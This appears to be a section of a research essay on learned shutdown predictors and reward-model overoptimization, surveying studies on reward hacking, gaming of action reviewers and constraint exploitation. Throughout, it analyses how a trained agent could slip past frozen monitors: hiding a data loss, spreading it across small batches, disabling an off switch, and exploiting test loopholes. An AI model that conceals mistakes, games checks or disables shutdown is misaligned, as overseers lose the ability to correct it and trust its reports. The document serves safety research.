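Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, trained small models to check a coding agent's actions before they run. The models allow an action, send the agent back with advice or pause for a person. They raised task completion by up to 14% on one benchmark. But most of the labels came from GPT-5.5, and human auditors rejected 25.3% of the interventions it proposed. The researchers did not train the coding agents against these models, so the experiment could not show whether agents trained that way would find gaps in the checks.

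In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that learns from a developer's own approvals and refusals. It updates after every decision, so five approvals on one file make it more likely to allow later changes to that file. An agent could exploit this by making harmless edits first, which freezing the classifier would prevent. The evaluation used simulated developers, whereas the models in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* learned from real users' interventions. Users rated live web agents 36.8% more useful with these models, but the models were built for collaboration rather than control.

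In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the agent learned under oversight, choosing between acting and asking while an overseer chose between trusting and checking. But the overseer, which stood in for a human, was a second language model that trained at the same time, so it was neither frozen nor an imitation of anyone. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used a rule-based overseer rather than an imitation of a human, although people who separately judged its decisions tended to agree with them.

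Commercial coding agents now work under automatic checks on a much larger scale. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI's Codex uses a separate model to approve actions outside its restricted workspace. They explain that the model is separate because training to finish tasks creates pressure to treat an approval check as one more obstacle, which also fits Road Runner. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, the reviewer examined 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three.

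The agent can also learn from a refusal what to try next, so OpenAI watches for attempts to game the reviewer and stops a run after repeated refusals. Anthropic's Claude Code has a similar limit and goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. These limits give the agent fewer chances within one session to find a way past the check. The Road Runner agent had millions of frames, and training carried each success over to the next attempt. Session limits would not stop successes from carrying over if developers later trained the agent on sessions in which it had got past the check.

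## How does training against a frozen learned model expose its errors?

The Road Runner agent that Saunders and colleagues trained found a gap in the frozen Blocker by chance, and reinforcement then led it to exploit that gap regularly. Policies exploit learned reward models similarly. Researchers have measured this exploitation more closely with reward models, because they can control how hard a policy optimizes and compare the reward model's scores with a known true score. The comparison with shutdown predictors is imperfect because a predictor would limit an agent instead of rewarding it, but in both cases training favours behaviour that the frozen model misjudges to the agent's advantage.

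### Choosing the highest score

The simplest form of optimization is best-of-n sampling, in which a policy generates $n$ answers and a program keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Suppose each score is the sum of the answer's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Answers sampled | Average score of the winner | Its true quality | Its error |
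|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

As with the cost estimates in constrained reinforcement learning, choosing the extreme creates a bias: the winning answer is partly good and partly overrated. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If $X$ is true quality, $Z$ is the error and both average zero, an answer with score $s$ has an expected true quality of

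$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

With equal variances, half of the winner's score is real. If the errors had half the standard deviation, 80% of it would be real.

True quality still rises in every row of the table. Noise of this kind inflates the scores but does not make harder optimization harmful. True quality falls only if the errors are uneven, with the worst ones among the highest scores.

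*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example small enough to calculate exactly, in which a policy can produce only five outputs and the proxy badly overrates the two rarest.

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

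The average true reward is 0.31 with one sample and rises to 0.68 with eight, because output c usually wins. It then falls to 0.35 with 64 samples and 0.10 with 1,000. Over the same range, the average proxy score rises from 0.30 to 0.78, 0.93 and almost 1.00, so someone who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement.

This proxy would probably pass an ordinary accuracy test. Its average error on the starting policy's outputs is about 0.05, and a random test set of 100 outputs has a 61% chance of not containing output e. By contrast, best-of-1,000 sampling returns e 99% of the time.

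In a second version of the example, the proxy's largest error is on the most common output, a, which is worthless but scores 0.90. Selection then makes the results worse from the start, and best-of-8 returns a more than 99% of the time. A policy therefore does not have to move far from its starting point to exploit an error. But developers would easily find this error, because it would appear in half of any test set.

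### Reaching unfamiliar situations

Best-of-n sampling can only choose among outputs from the starting policy. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, as it did in Road Runner, and after many rounds the policy regularly produces outputs that the original almost never would.

Training the policy causes distribution shift, because the reward model learned only from the original policy's outputs. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data, so it learns to reward length and keeps doing so beyond the point where extra words help.

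The two effects reinforce each other. Selection favours overrated outputs, and drift leads to regions where larger overestimates are available to select.

### The 2022 measurements

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, were the first to measure in detail how far a policy can optimize against a learned reward model before true quality falls. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimized policies against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

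They measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy makes each output than the starting policy did:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Best-of-n sampling has a divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples. Writing $d$ for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed two simple curves:

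$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement, after subtracting the loss from ordinary noise, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the proxy becomes less accurate away from its training data.

Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, the gold score is highest at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. For reinforcement learning the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain is gone at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence. (The second curve is not accurate very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.)

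The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 samples, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so policies could optimize against them for longer. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance.

Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on KL divergence did not improve the trade-off between distance and quality. It only made training settle earlier, much like early stopping, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. They also found that a policy with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy more than one with 1.2 billion, and the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both. That is mildly reassuring about capability, but the comparison covers only two sizes of a model family that was already old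 in 2022. The researchers expected their curves to break down for policies that can deliberately manipulate a proxy.

They also calculated that replacing the proxy with a retrained one $k$ times at equal intervals should raise the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$, if the constants stay the same. Going from one round to four then helps as much as going from four to sixteen. This fits the later experiment by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, in which most of the benefit came in the first three rounds.

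Later work supports the general shape of the reinforcement-learning curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of small models and found that true quality levelled off instead of collapsing, although 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score did not reflect true quality.

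Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much further a policy can safely go if the proxy has more data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the largest attainable gain in true quality grows as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted divergence. Past roughly $\log M$ nats, further optimization can only exploit errors. The logarithm makes data a slow remedy. By this rule, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about a quarter. The measured peaks fitted the formula closely, but a plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well (0.990 against 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth.

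### Why a distance penalty can fail

Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, in the hope of keeping the policy where the proxy is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. An error $X$ is heavy-tailed if the chance of very large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

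$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\, P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

If a proxy's error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$ under the starting policy, one output in a million is overrated by more than 1,000. A new policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average score by at least 10 while diverging from the starting policy by only about 0.08 nats. If it instead produces outputs overrated by more than a million, once in every 100,000 attempts, the average score still rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only 0.00015 nats. True quality is practically unchanged in both cases, because nearly all the outputs are the same as before.

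The same strategy fails if large errors are exponentially rare. If the error exceeds $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$, each of these policies would have a divergence of about 10 nats, so the penalty would be substantial. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed in this sense and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then gradually relaxing the penalty makes true quality grow without limit. They doubt that independence holds in practice.

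They also looked at two real reward models, one small and one medium-sized. The score distributions mostly looked light-tailed. A direct search for strings with extreme scores found some, but these were so improbable under an ordinary language model that using them even 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of over 13 nats from that model, for a tiny gain. The theorem therefore describes a possible failure, but probably not the one that produced the curves Gao and colleagues measured.

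### An experiment with an exact true reward

A gold model is itself learned, so it can also be wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task where a program can compute the true reward exactly. The task also resembles oversight of agents.

A gate is a list of rules for allowing or blocking an AI agent's tool call based on ten facts, such as the tool, the user's role and whether the message contains credentials. The facts have 124,416 possible combinations. A language model with 4 billion parameters receives one combination, the rules and the gate's decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences.

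A good explanation cites the facts that mattered and leaves out the rest. The program can run through every combination, so it can find each smallest set of facts that settles the decision regardless of the others. The true reward is the F1 score of the cited facts against these sets, with deductions for excessive length or stating the wrong decision.

The researchers then damaged the reward in seven ways, each modelled on a shortcut developers take. They trained the same starting model for 150 steps against each version and measured true quality on 96 cases from gates it had not seen in training. The starting model scored 0.731. Where the table shows two results for the same flaw, they come from separate runs.

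| Training reward | Its flaw | True quality after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Asks only whether the cited facts are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Asks only whether the relevant facts appear | 0.692 |
| Decision only | Checks the stated decision and ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| 5% noise | Misreads 5% of facts as cited or uncited | 0.821 |
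| 15% noise | Misreads 15% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| 30% noise | Misreads 30% | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | Cannot tell related facts apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the gate's rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | Uses another model to read off the cited facts | 0.865 |

In the first sufficiency run, the proxy score reached 0.940 while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations with unneeded facts, because citing nearly every fact ensures that the cited facts are enough to settle the decision. One explanation from the end of training cited eight facts, five of them irrelevant, and received a perfect proxy score but a true score of 0.55. The explanations did not get longer, so a check on length would have missed the change. The recall-only reward uses a different formula but has the same weakness, and it also led to padding.

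The decision-only reward failed in another way. Nearly every answer stated the right decision and got full marks, so in 137 of the 150 steps all the answers scored the same and the policy had nothing to learn from.

This kind of training depends on how answers to the same question compare with each other, and the rewards that did little harm ranked explanations well even though they were not especially accurate. The proxy with a missing rule gave its policy an average of 0.619 in one run and 0.458 in the other, far below the true quality of more than 0.8, but it usually scored better explanations above worse ones. The language-model judge also ranked explanations well, and its policy ended up as good as those trained on the exact reward.

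Arunkumar and colleagues could largely predict these outcomes without training anything. They wrote test explanations of known quality and counted how often each proxy scored the worse of two higher. The rate was 21% for the sufficiency reward, 50% for the decision-only reward, and between 2% and 4% for a missing rule. Some proxies scored explanations too high on average (optimistic) and others too low (pessimistic). At the same rate of misranking, optimistic proxies did about 2.3 times as much damage. Training can push the policy towards behaviour that a proxy overrates, provided that the policy can produce it, whereas a pessimistic error mostly wastes good attempts.

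### What did not replicate

The researchers repeated the work with different software, two models and several training set-ups, and found the same effect, but smaller. In all ten repeat runs, training on the sufficiency reward gave lower true quality than training on the exact reward, and in seven the gap was more than two standard errors. The loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. They tested whether the size of the trainable part of the model, the numerical precision or the amount of training explained why the loss was smaller, and none of them did.

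Optimistic errors again did more harm, with a ratio of 3.2, but the uncertainty ran from 1.0 to 10.5. Competence seemed to act as a threshold, contrary to the prediction that damage would rise steadily as the policy became more competent. One weak model showed almost no effect until it received more initial training, after which the loss rose from 0.017 to 0.087.

Another test used 14 real access policies published for cloud software. These were so easy to explain that training against any of the rewards had little effect, and no loss was clearly different from zero. No model in the study had more than about 4 billion parameters, and the encouraging result for the language-model judge comes from a single run. The experiment is weak evidence about how much damage to expect, though it is good evidence about which kinds of error a trained model exploits.

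### Learning what the evaluator will accept

The policies in these experiments could exploit a proxy without containing any information about it. More capable models seem to acquire such information during training. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tracked this in language models that learned to solve programming problems.

The reward was the share of tests that a solution passed, but the test program had three loopholes. One let a solution return an object that compared as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeded. A complete set of tests, not used in training, measured whether solutions worked. The researchers counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the flawed tests and at most 0.1 on the complete ones.

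At regular points in training, the model answered questions about a collection of solutions, including hacks. The questions were whether each solution solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and what loophole might explain its acceptance. Two other language models graded the answers. Because the collection stayed the same, any change in the grades came from the model in training.

| Training step | What happened in the main experiment |
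|---|---|
| 27 | The model began to distinguish correct from incorrect solutions |
| 47 | It began to predict what the tests would accept |
| 103 | It began to identify usable loopholes |
| 164 | Hacks made up at least a quarter of its own solutions, and stayed there |

The share passing the flawed tests rose to 86%, while the share passing the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%, much like the curves from 2022. At step 40, the model's written reasoning described 82% of the hacks in the collection as correct solutions. By step 200, it described 74% of them as wrong.

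The model's answers to the questions gave earlier warning of hacking than its behaviour did. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of solutions were hacks, those with high grades on all three questions reached a hack rate of 37% 20 steps later. Checkpoints that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but had low grades reached 25%. The model's ordinary reasoning was less informative because it omitted about a third of the knowledge of loopholes that the questions revealed.

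The researchers then changed the tests partway through training. When they closed two of the loopholes, between 85% and 91% of the remaining hacks used the third. When they switched to the complete tests, the hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but the model still did as well on the questions about loopholes. After 80 steps they brought back the flawed tests, and sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

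These results come from programming tasks with loopholes the researchers planted. They do not show that a model would work out a learned predictor's errors as easily, because those errors may have no short description like "make every comparison succeed".

### From reward models to a shutdown predictor

For a shutdown predictor, the equivalent of an optimistic error is a missed stop. An agent rewarded for finishing tasks gains from missed stops, so their rate would tend to rise during training even though the predictor's parameters stay fixed. It would rise most where the agent can easily produce the behaviour that the predictor overlooks, such as spreading data loss over many small batches.

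Extreme errors are less of a concern. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward rules out the failure they describe, and a probability cannot be wrong by more than 1. But boundedness gives little protection at the precision a baseline needs. Wahi derives a limit on how much optimization can add to a proxy's average error:

$$\text{added error} \;\le\; w\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

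Here $w$ is the width of the range of possible errors, which is 2 for a probability. The bound guarantees an added error of at most 0.01, the tolerance used in the earlier examples, only if the agent moves no more than 0.00005 nats from its starting policy. Choosing the better of two samples already moves it 0.19 nats. The real added error may be far smaller than the bound, but a cap on divergence cannot guarantee that.

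The good results for proxies that rank well carry over least here. A predictor that returned half of every true probability would rank all situations perfectly and make a harmless reward. As a baseline, it would return 0.15 where the truth is 0.30, which would allow serious concealment. Even if both sides of the constraint came from this predictor, the agent could lower the true chance of shutdown by 0.02 under a tolerance of 0.01. An outdated rule that did little harm in the gate experiment could therefore do harm here.

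Developers also cannot use the 2022 curves to determine how much training is safe. The curves' constants are specific to particular reward models that score single answers, whereas a shutdown predictor evaluates long histories. Researchers also found each peak using a true score they could compute at any time. Developers have no such score for an agent that hides its mistakes, so its true performance could peak and then fall without any sign in the logs.

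The persistence that Beigi and colleagues observed is another reason to restart the agent from an earlier version whenever developers replace the predictor. An agent that has learned to look for gaps in one predictor may find those in the next one sooner. Hiding the predictor's estimates from the agent would probably slow this learning but not prevent it. The programming models learned to exploit loopholes from the reward for passing the tests, without ever seeing the tests or a description of the loopholes.

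## Is a predictor used in a constraint harder to exploit than one used as a reward?

An agent trained with a reward model is rewarded for every increase in the model's score. A shutdown predictor used as a constraint would only limit what the agent may do, so the agent should have less reason to look for errors in it, though how much less depends on what each error would let it do.

### What each error does to the set of allowed actions

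Let $\hat b(x_t)$ be the predictor's estimate of the true baseline $b(x_t)$, and let $q(x_t,a)$ be the chance of shutdown after action $a$, as before. The agent may choose any action in the set

$$A(x_t) = \{\,a : q(x_t,a) \ge \hat b(x_t) - \varepsilon\,\}$$

If the predictor underestimates the baseline by $e$, the set grows to include actions that lower the chance of shutdown by up to $\varepsilon + e$. If it overestimates the baseline by some $e$ larger than $\varepsilon$, the set contains only actions that raise the chance of shutdown, by at least $e - \varepsilon$.

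Suppose the agent that deleted 200 customer records by mistake has a 0.40 chance of being shut down if it reports the deletion fully, 0.20 if it reports it vaguely, 0.08 if it says nothing and 0.02 if it disables the off switch. The tolerance is 0.01, and the agent finishes the job unless someone shuts it down.

| Estimated baseline | Lowest chance of shutdown allowed | Best allowed option for the task | Chance of finishing |
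|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.59 | None of the four | – |
| 0.40 | 0.39 | Full report | 60% |
| 0.21 | 0.20 | Vague report | 80% |
| 0.09 | 0.08 | Silence | 92% |
| 0.03 | 0.02 | Disabling the switch | 98% |
| 0.001 | Below zero | Disabling the switch | 98% |

The estimate of 0.60 is a false alarm, and even a full report fails the test. If nothing the agent can do, such as exaggerating the loss, raises the chance of shutdown to 0.59, it has no allowed action. If the agent can fall back on the reference behaviour, it reports fully and carries on, losing only whatever better options it had. Thorstad calls such losses of performance a safety tax.

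The estimates below 0.40 are missed stops, and the error grows as the estimate falls. No fallback helps with these because the agent passes the test. A false alarm leaves a job unfinished and leads to a complaint, but after a missed stop the job is finished and the report is reassuring. Developers who respond to the complaints by widening the tolerance would therefore get fewer false alarms but more missed stops, which are harder to notice. At a tolerance of 0.20, the vague report passes even if the predictor is exactly right.

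Training also favours missed stops over false alarms, much as it favoured optimistic errors in the gate experiment. In work on constrained reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues add that the learning rule carries underestimated costs back into the agent's estimates for earlier situations, while overestimates spread little because the agent avoids the actions whose costs it overestimates.

### Why a limit might attract less exploitation

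The last two rows of the table support using the predictor as a constraint. Once the estimate has fallen to 0.03, the agent can take its preferred action, and a history that lowers the estimate to 0.001 gives it no further benefit. A reward model would keep rewarding the lower estimate. On a job where nothing has gone wrong, the agent's preferred action already passes, so it gains nothing from an error in the predictor. Training therefore encourages the agent to exploit errors only in episodes where honesty would leave it worse off, and this pressure stops before the extreme inputs where overoptimization causes most of its harm.

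*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested a related idea on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which had to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One proxy compared its wording with the real reply, and the other compared the intent, such as asking a question or giving information. An average of other text measures was used to estimate true quality. As either proxy score increased, this estimate rose and then fell.

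The researchers found these turning points and trained the policy to reach them while staying close to the original model. Two versions of the method beat ordinary reward maximization. The better one, which held each proxy at its turning point, was also more stable when training ran three times as long. Setting the thresholds 10% too high or too low made the results worse.

This supports the idea that a proxy does less harm when a policy stops optimizing it, but the researchers needed some access to true quality to find the stopping point. Their second-best version, which is closer to a shutdown constraint, required a minimum score on each proxy but set no maximum. The intent score still drifted past its turning point, even though the policy earned nothing for the excess. Removing the incentive to lower a shutdown estimate may likewise not keep the estimate from changing.

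The table also shows that between 0.40 and 0.03, a lower estimate lets the agent finish more often, with the gain levelling off only at the lowest estimates. If the agent can leave out one detail at a time, it therefore gains from almost every small drop in the estimate.

### One gap is enough

An agent can exploit a constraint without finding an extreme input. If the predictor estimates the chance of shutdown at 0.09 when it should be 0.40, the agent is allowed to stay silent. The full value of finishing the job is the agent's incentive to seek out situations where the predictor makes that mistake.

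Engineers have measured the effect of this kind of pressure. They often replace a slow simulation with a fast learned model and let an optimizer find the cheapest design that the model accepts. They add a safety margin large enough to cover the model's error on, say, 90% of random designs. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a margin guarantees nothing about the design the optimizer picks.

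The proof uses a design with two numbers, $u$ and $v$, each between 0 and 1. The true rule is $u + v \le 1$, but the learned model ignores $u$ and requires only $v \le 1$. Its error is therefore $u$, and a margin of 0.9 covers the error for 90% of random designs. With the margin, the rule becomes $v \le 0.1$. An optimizer that maximizes both numbers returns $u = 1$ and $v = 0.1$, whose sum of 1.1 breaks the true rule. This happens every time because the margin was calibrated on random designs, while the optimizer always picks $u = 1$, where the model's error is largest.

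They then tested margins on three simulated systems, using 1,000 different objectives for each.

| System | Broke the true limit, no margin | Broke the true limit, with margin |
|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Williams–Otto chemical plant | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Hanoi water network | 50.7% | 48.5% |

The margin covered between 89% and 94% of random designs in these tests, but it made almost no difference to the designs the optimizer chose. In a further study of the first two systems, coverage of the chosen designs fell as low as 17%. Coverage of random designs equally close to the limit was 12 to 70 percentage points higher in almost every run, so the problem was mainly the optimizer's selection, not the model's accuracy near the limit. Changing the objective to pull the optimizer away from the limit returned coverage to 100% in 28 of 30 runs.

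In *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025) had reported better results with a margin that widens where the learned model is less certain. On 100 versions of the methane problem, their method met its 90% target. No single model did, and ensembles came close only when they used neural networks. The method's guarantee assumes, roughly, that whether the learned constraint accepts a design is independent of whether the margin covers the model's error. When Thind and colleagues applied the method to the same reactor with different learned models and objectives, 33% of the chosen designs broke the true limit.

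An agent should find gaps more slowly than these optimizers did, because they worked directly with the learned model's formula, which an agent would not have. Its situation is otherwise similar, because the task pushes it up against the limit. Auditors can also look for behaviour that clusters just inside a limit, as a later section explains.

Thind and colleagues succeeded by checking the true limit at the designs the optimizer chose. They approved a margin only if at most 19 of 300 new designs broke the limit. When they rechecked 22 approved margins on new objectives, none had a violation rate above 5%, against a target of 12%. But choosing and approving one margin took 1,800 simulator runs, and a different optimizer would need a new approval. For a shutdown predictor, each run would be a staged episode with real overseers. At five minutes each, 1,800 episodes would take 150 hours, and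 training the agent further would make the approval out of date.

### What priority over the task changes

Most constrained training applies a weighted penalty to violations. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) proves that if no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$, a penalty weight of at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$ keeps the best policy's average violation below $\epsilon$. With a maximum reward of 10 and a permitted average violation of 0.01, that weight is 1,000, and it grows without limit as the permitted violation shrinks. Lexical priority avoids this because it uses no penalty weight.

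Neither approach helps where the predictor is wrong. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) shows this with two actions, a safe one with a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, and an unsafe one with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The cost model's training data didn't include the unsafe event, so the model predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. With penalty weight $\beta$, the unsafe action scores $1 - \beta \times 0 = 1$ and the safe action scores 0. The training process observes the real costs and keeps raising $\beta$, but the scores never change. Under lexical priority, both actions pass the test, so the agent takes the unsafe one for its higher reward. In that example, developers could at least see from the ever-rising weight that something was wrong, but they would get no such signal from an agent that successfully hides its mistakes.

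### Learned limits in language-model training

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) made the best-known use of a learned constraint on a language model in *Safe RLHF*. They trained a reward model on people's judgements of which answers were more helpful, and a separate cost model on judgements of which were more harmful. A positive cost meant an answer was harmful. They then trained the policy to maximize reward subject to a limit on cost. The weight on the cost penalty rose when the policy exceeded the limit and fell when it complied.

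After three rounds, human labellers considered 2.45% of answers harmful, down from 53.08%. In a separate comparison after the first round, the adjustable weight balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any of seven fixed weights. This is good evidence that a learned limit can change behaviour and not just the cost model's scores. It is weaker evidence about a frozen limit, because before the second and third rounds the researchers searched for prompts that still drew harmful answers, collected new labels and trained a new cost model. Even then, the cost models of those rounds classified only about 85% of answers correctly as harmful or harmless, compared with 96% in the first.

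Dai and colleagues wanted to keep the cost of every answer at or below zero, but they could not guarantee this for all possible answers, so they limited the average cost. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) makes the same compromise. Under an average limit, low-cost answers can offset high-cost ones. If 90 answers have a cost of −1 and ten have a cost of 9, the average is zero and the policy complies. With a shutdown constraint of this kind, an agent could hide one serious loss and still comply by over-reporting trivial ones. The task-wide budget described earlier prevents this because it counts every reduction in the chance of shutdown and gives no credit for increases.

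Pandit and colleagues found that the cost model from *Safe RLHF* reacts to words more than to meaning. When a novelist asked how a character might pick a lock, the reply was to call a locksmith or wait. The model rated this harmless reply unsafe, with a score of 0.80, and gave 0.70 to a refusal that called social engineering dangerous and unethical. They warn that harmful answers can pass if they lack the words the model reacts to. They were promoting a competing method and may have picked striking cases, but a policy trained against such a model could easily get around it by avoiding those words.

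The fault comes partly from the model's training, which required it to rank answers against each other as well as label them. Five answers to one prompt yield ten comparisons but only five labels, and a harmless answer that loses its comparisons can get a score that marks it as harmful. Developers of a shutdown predictor can avoid this by training it on what overseers decided in each episode rather than on which of two episodes looked worse.

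Statistical guarantees do not remove the problem either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) train a policy under a deliberately strict limit on its average score from a learned cost model, then test it on prompts it has not seen. If the test does not show with enough confidence that the average score is acceptable, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" instead of a policy. They prove that the procedure rarely returns an unsafe policy, but "unsafe" here is defined by the cost model's scores. If the cost model gives low scores to some kind of harmful answer, those answers help the policy pass.

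### How many plans would an agent have to try?

Suppose that each of $N$ plans independently has a 0.001 chance of being a useful missed stop, meaning that the predictor's error permits it and it helps the agent to finish. The chance that at least one such plan exists is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^N$$

This is 63% for 1,000 plans and above 99.99% for 10,000. Making the predictor ten times more reliable lowers the second figure to 63%, but it rises above 99.99% again if the agent has ten times as many plans to choose from.

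Real errors are correlated, because a predictor that misjudges one plan will probably misjudge similar ones. This makes gaps rarer but easier to find. Suppose the 10,000 plans fall into 100 groups of 100, and the predictor is right or wrong about each group as a whole. The average number of useful plans is still ten, but the chance that any gap exists drops to 9.5%, and any gap contains at least 100 plans. If a gap exists, an agent that tries 100 plans at random finds it about 63% of the time. If ten useful plans were scattered among the 10,000, the same search would succeed only about 10% of the time.

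A gap does no harm until the agent comes across it. An agent in a single session may consider only a few plans, but training involves far more attempts, as it did in Road Runner, and small omissions that slightly raise reward can lead to larger ones. The figure of 0.001 is invented, and nobody appears to have measured the real one for a shutdown predictor. The calculation mainly shows that a low error rate per plan is little reassurance unless the agent also considers few plans.

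### Steering towards a low estimate

An agent's actions also determine which histories the predictor later scores. For example, the predictor that underrates losses spread over many small batches might return 0.09 for them when the true baseline is 0.40.

An agent that has just lost 200 records in one large batch might rearrange the work so that the loss looks like many small ones. If the same frozen predictor supplies both sides of the constraint, the rearrangement fails the test, because $q$ is the average baseline at the next step and the change shows up as a fall from 0.40 to 0.09. If $q$ comes from a separate, accurate source, the rearrangement passes, because the true chance of shutdown has not changed. The lower estimate then applies at the next step, and the agent may keep silent.

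Neither arrangement catches an agent that works in small batches from the start. Nothing has gone wrong yet, so the estimate is low however the agent works. When the loss happens, the true baseline jumps to 0.40, but the estimate rises only to 0.09. The test detects nothing because no action by the agent lowered the estimate. The agent does not have to plan this, because training on finished tasks favours small batches. On jobs with a loss, silent agents that work in small batches finish 92% of the time, compared with 60% for honest ones.

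A common solution is to update the learned limit as the policy changes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) trains a cost model in advance, then adjusts it during the policy's training using new labels on a small sample of the policy's current behavior. That would expose the small batches, but it gives up the protection that freezing provides.

### The other side of the inequality

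Even a perfect baseline does not help if the agent overestimates the chance of shutdown that its own action leaves. Let $e_b$ be the amount by which the predictor underestimates $b$, and $e_q$ the amount by which the agent overestimates $q$. An action passes whenever

$$q(x_t,a) \;\ge\; b(x_t) - \varepsilon - (e_b + e_q)$$

The two errors add up. With a correct baseline of 0.40, silence passes the constraint if the agent estimates its chance of shutdown, $q$, at 0.39 when the truth is 0.08. Training on finished tasks rewards this mistake just as it would reward a low baseline. If the agent calculates $q$ itself, freezing the predictor therefore only moves the bias from the baseline to $q$.

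Adding a fixed safety margin to the agent's estimates may not solve this. When Gao and colleagues added constants to their agents' cost estimates, adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3. Storing the unsafe situations the agent had already visited and raising the estimates for similar ones worked better, and brought the average error close to zero. But that method depends on the environment reporting each unsafe visit, so an omission that nobody notices would never be stored.

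If the frozen predictor is used for both sides, the agent no longer does the calculation. But the agent can still pass by staying silent if the predictor does not recognise that the missing facts matter, as with the new privacy rule. Someone also has to forecast what history each action will lead to, and if the agent supplies this forecast, it can bias the result.

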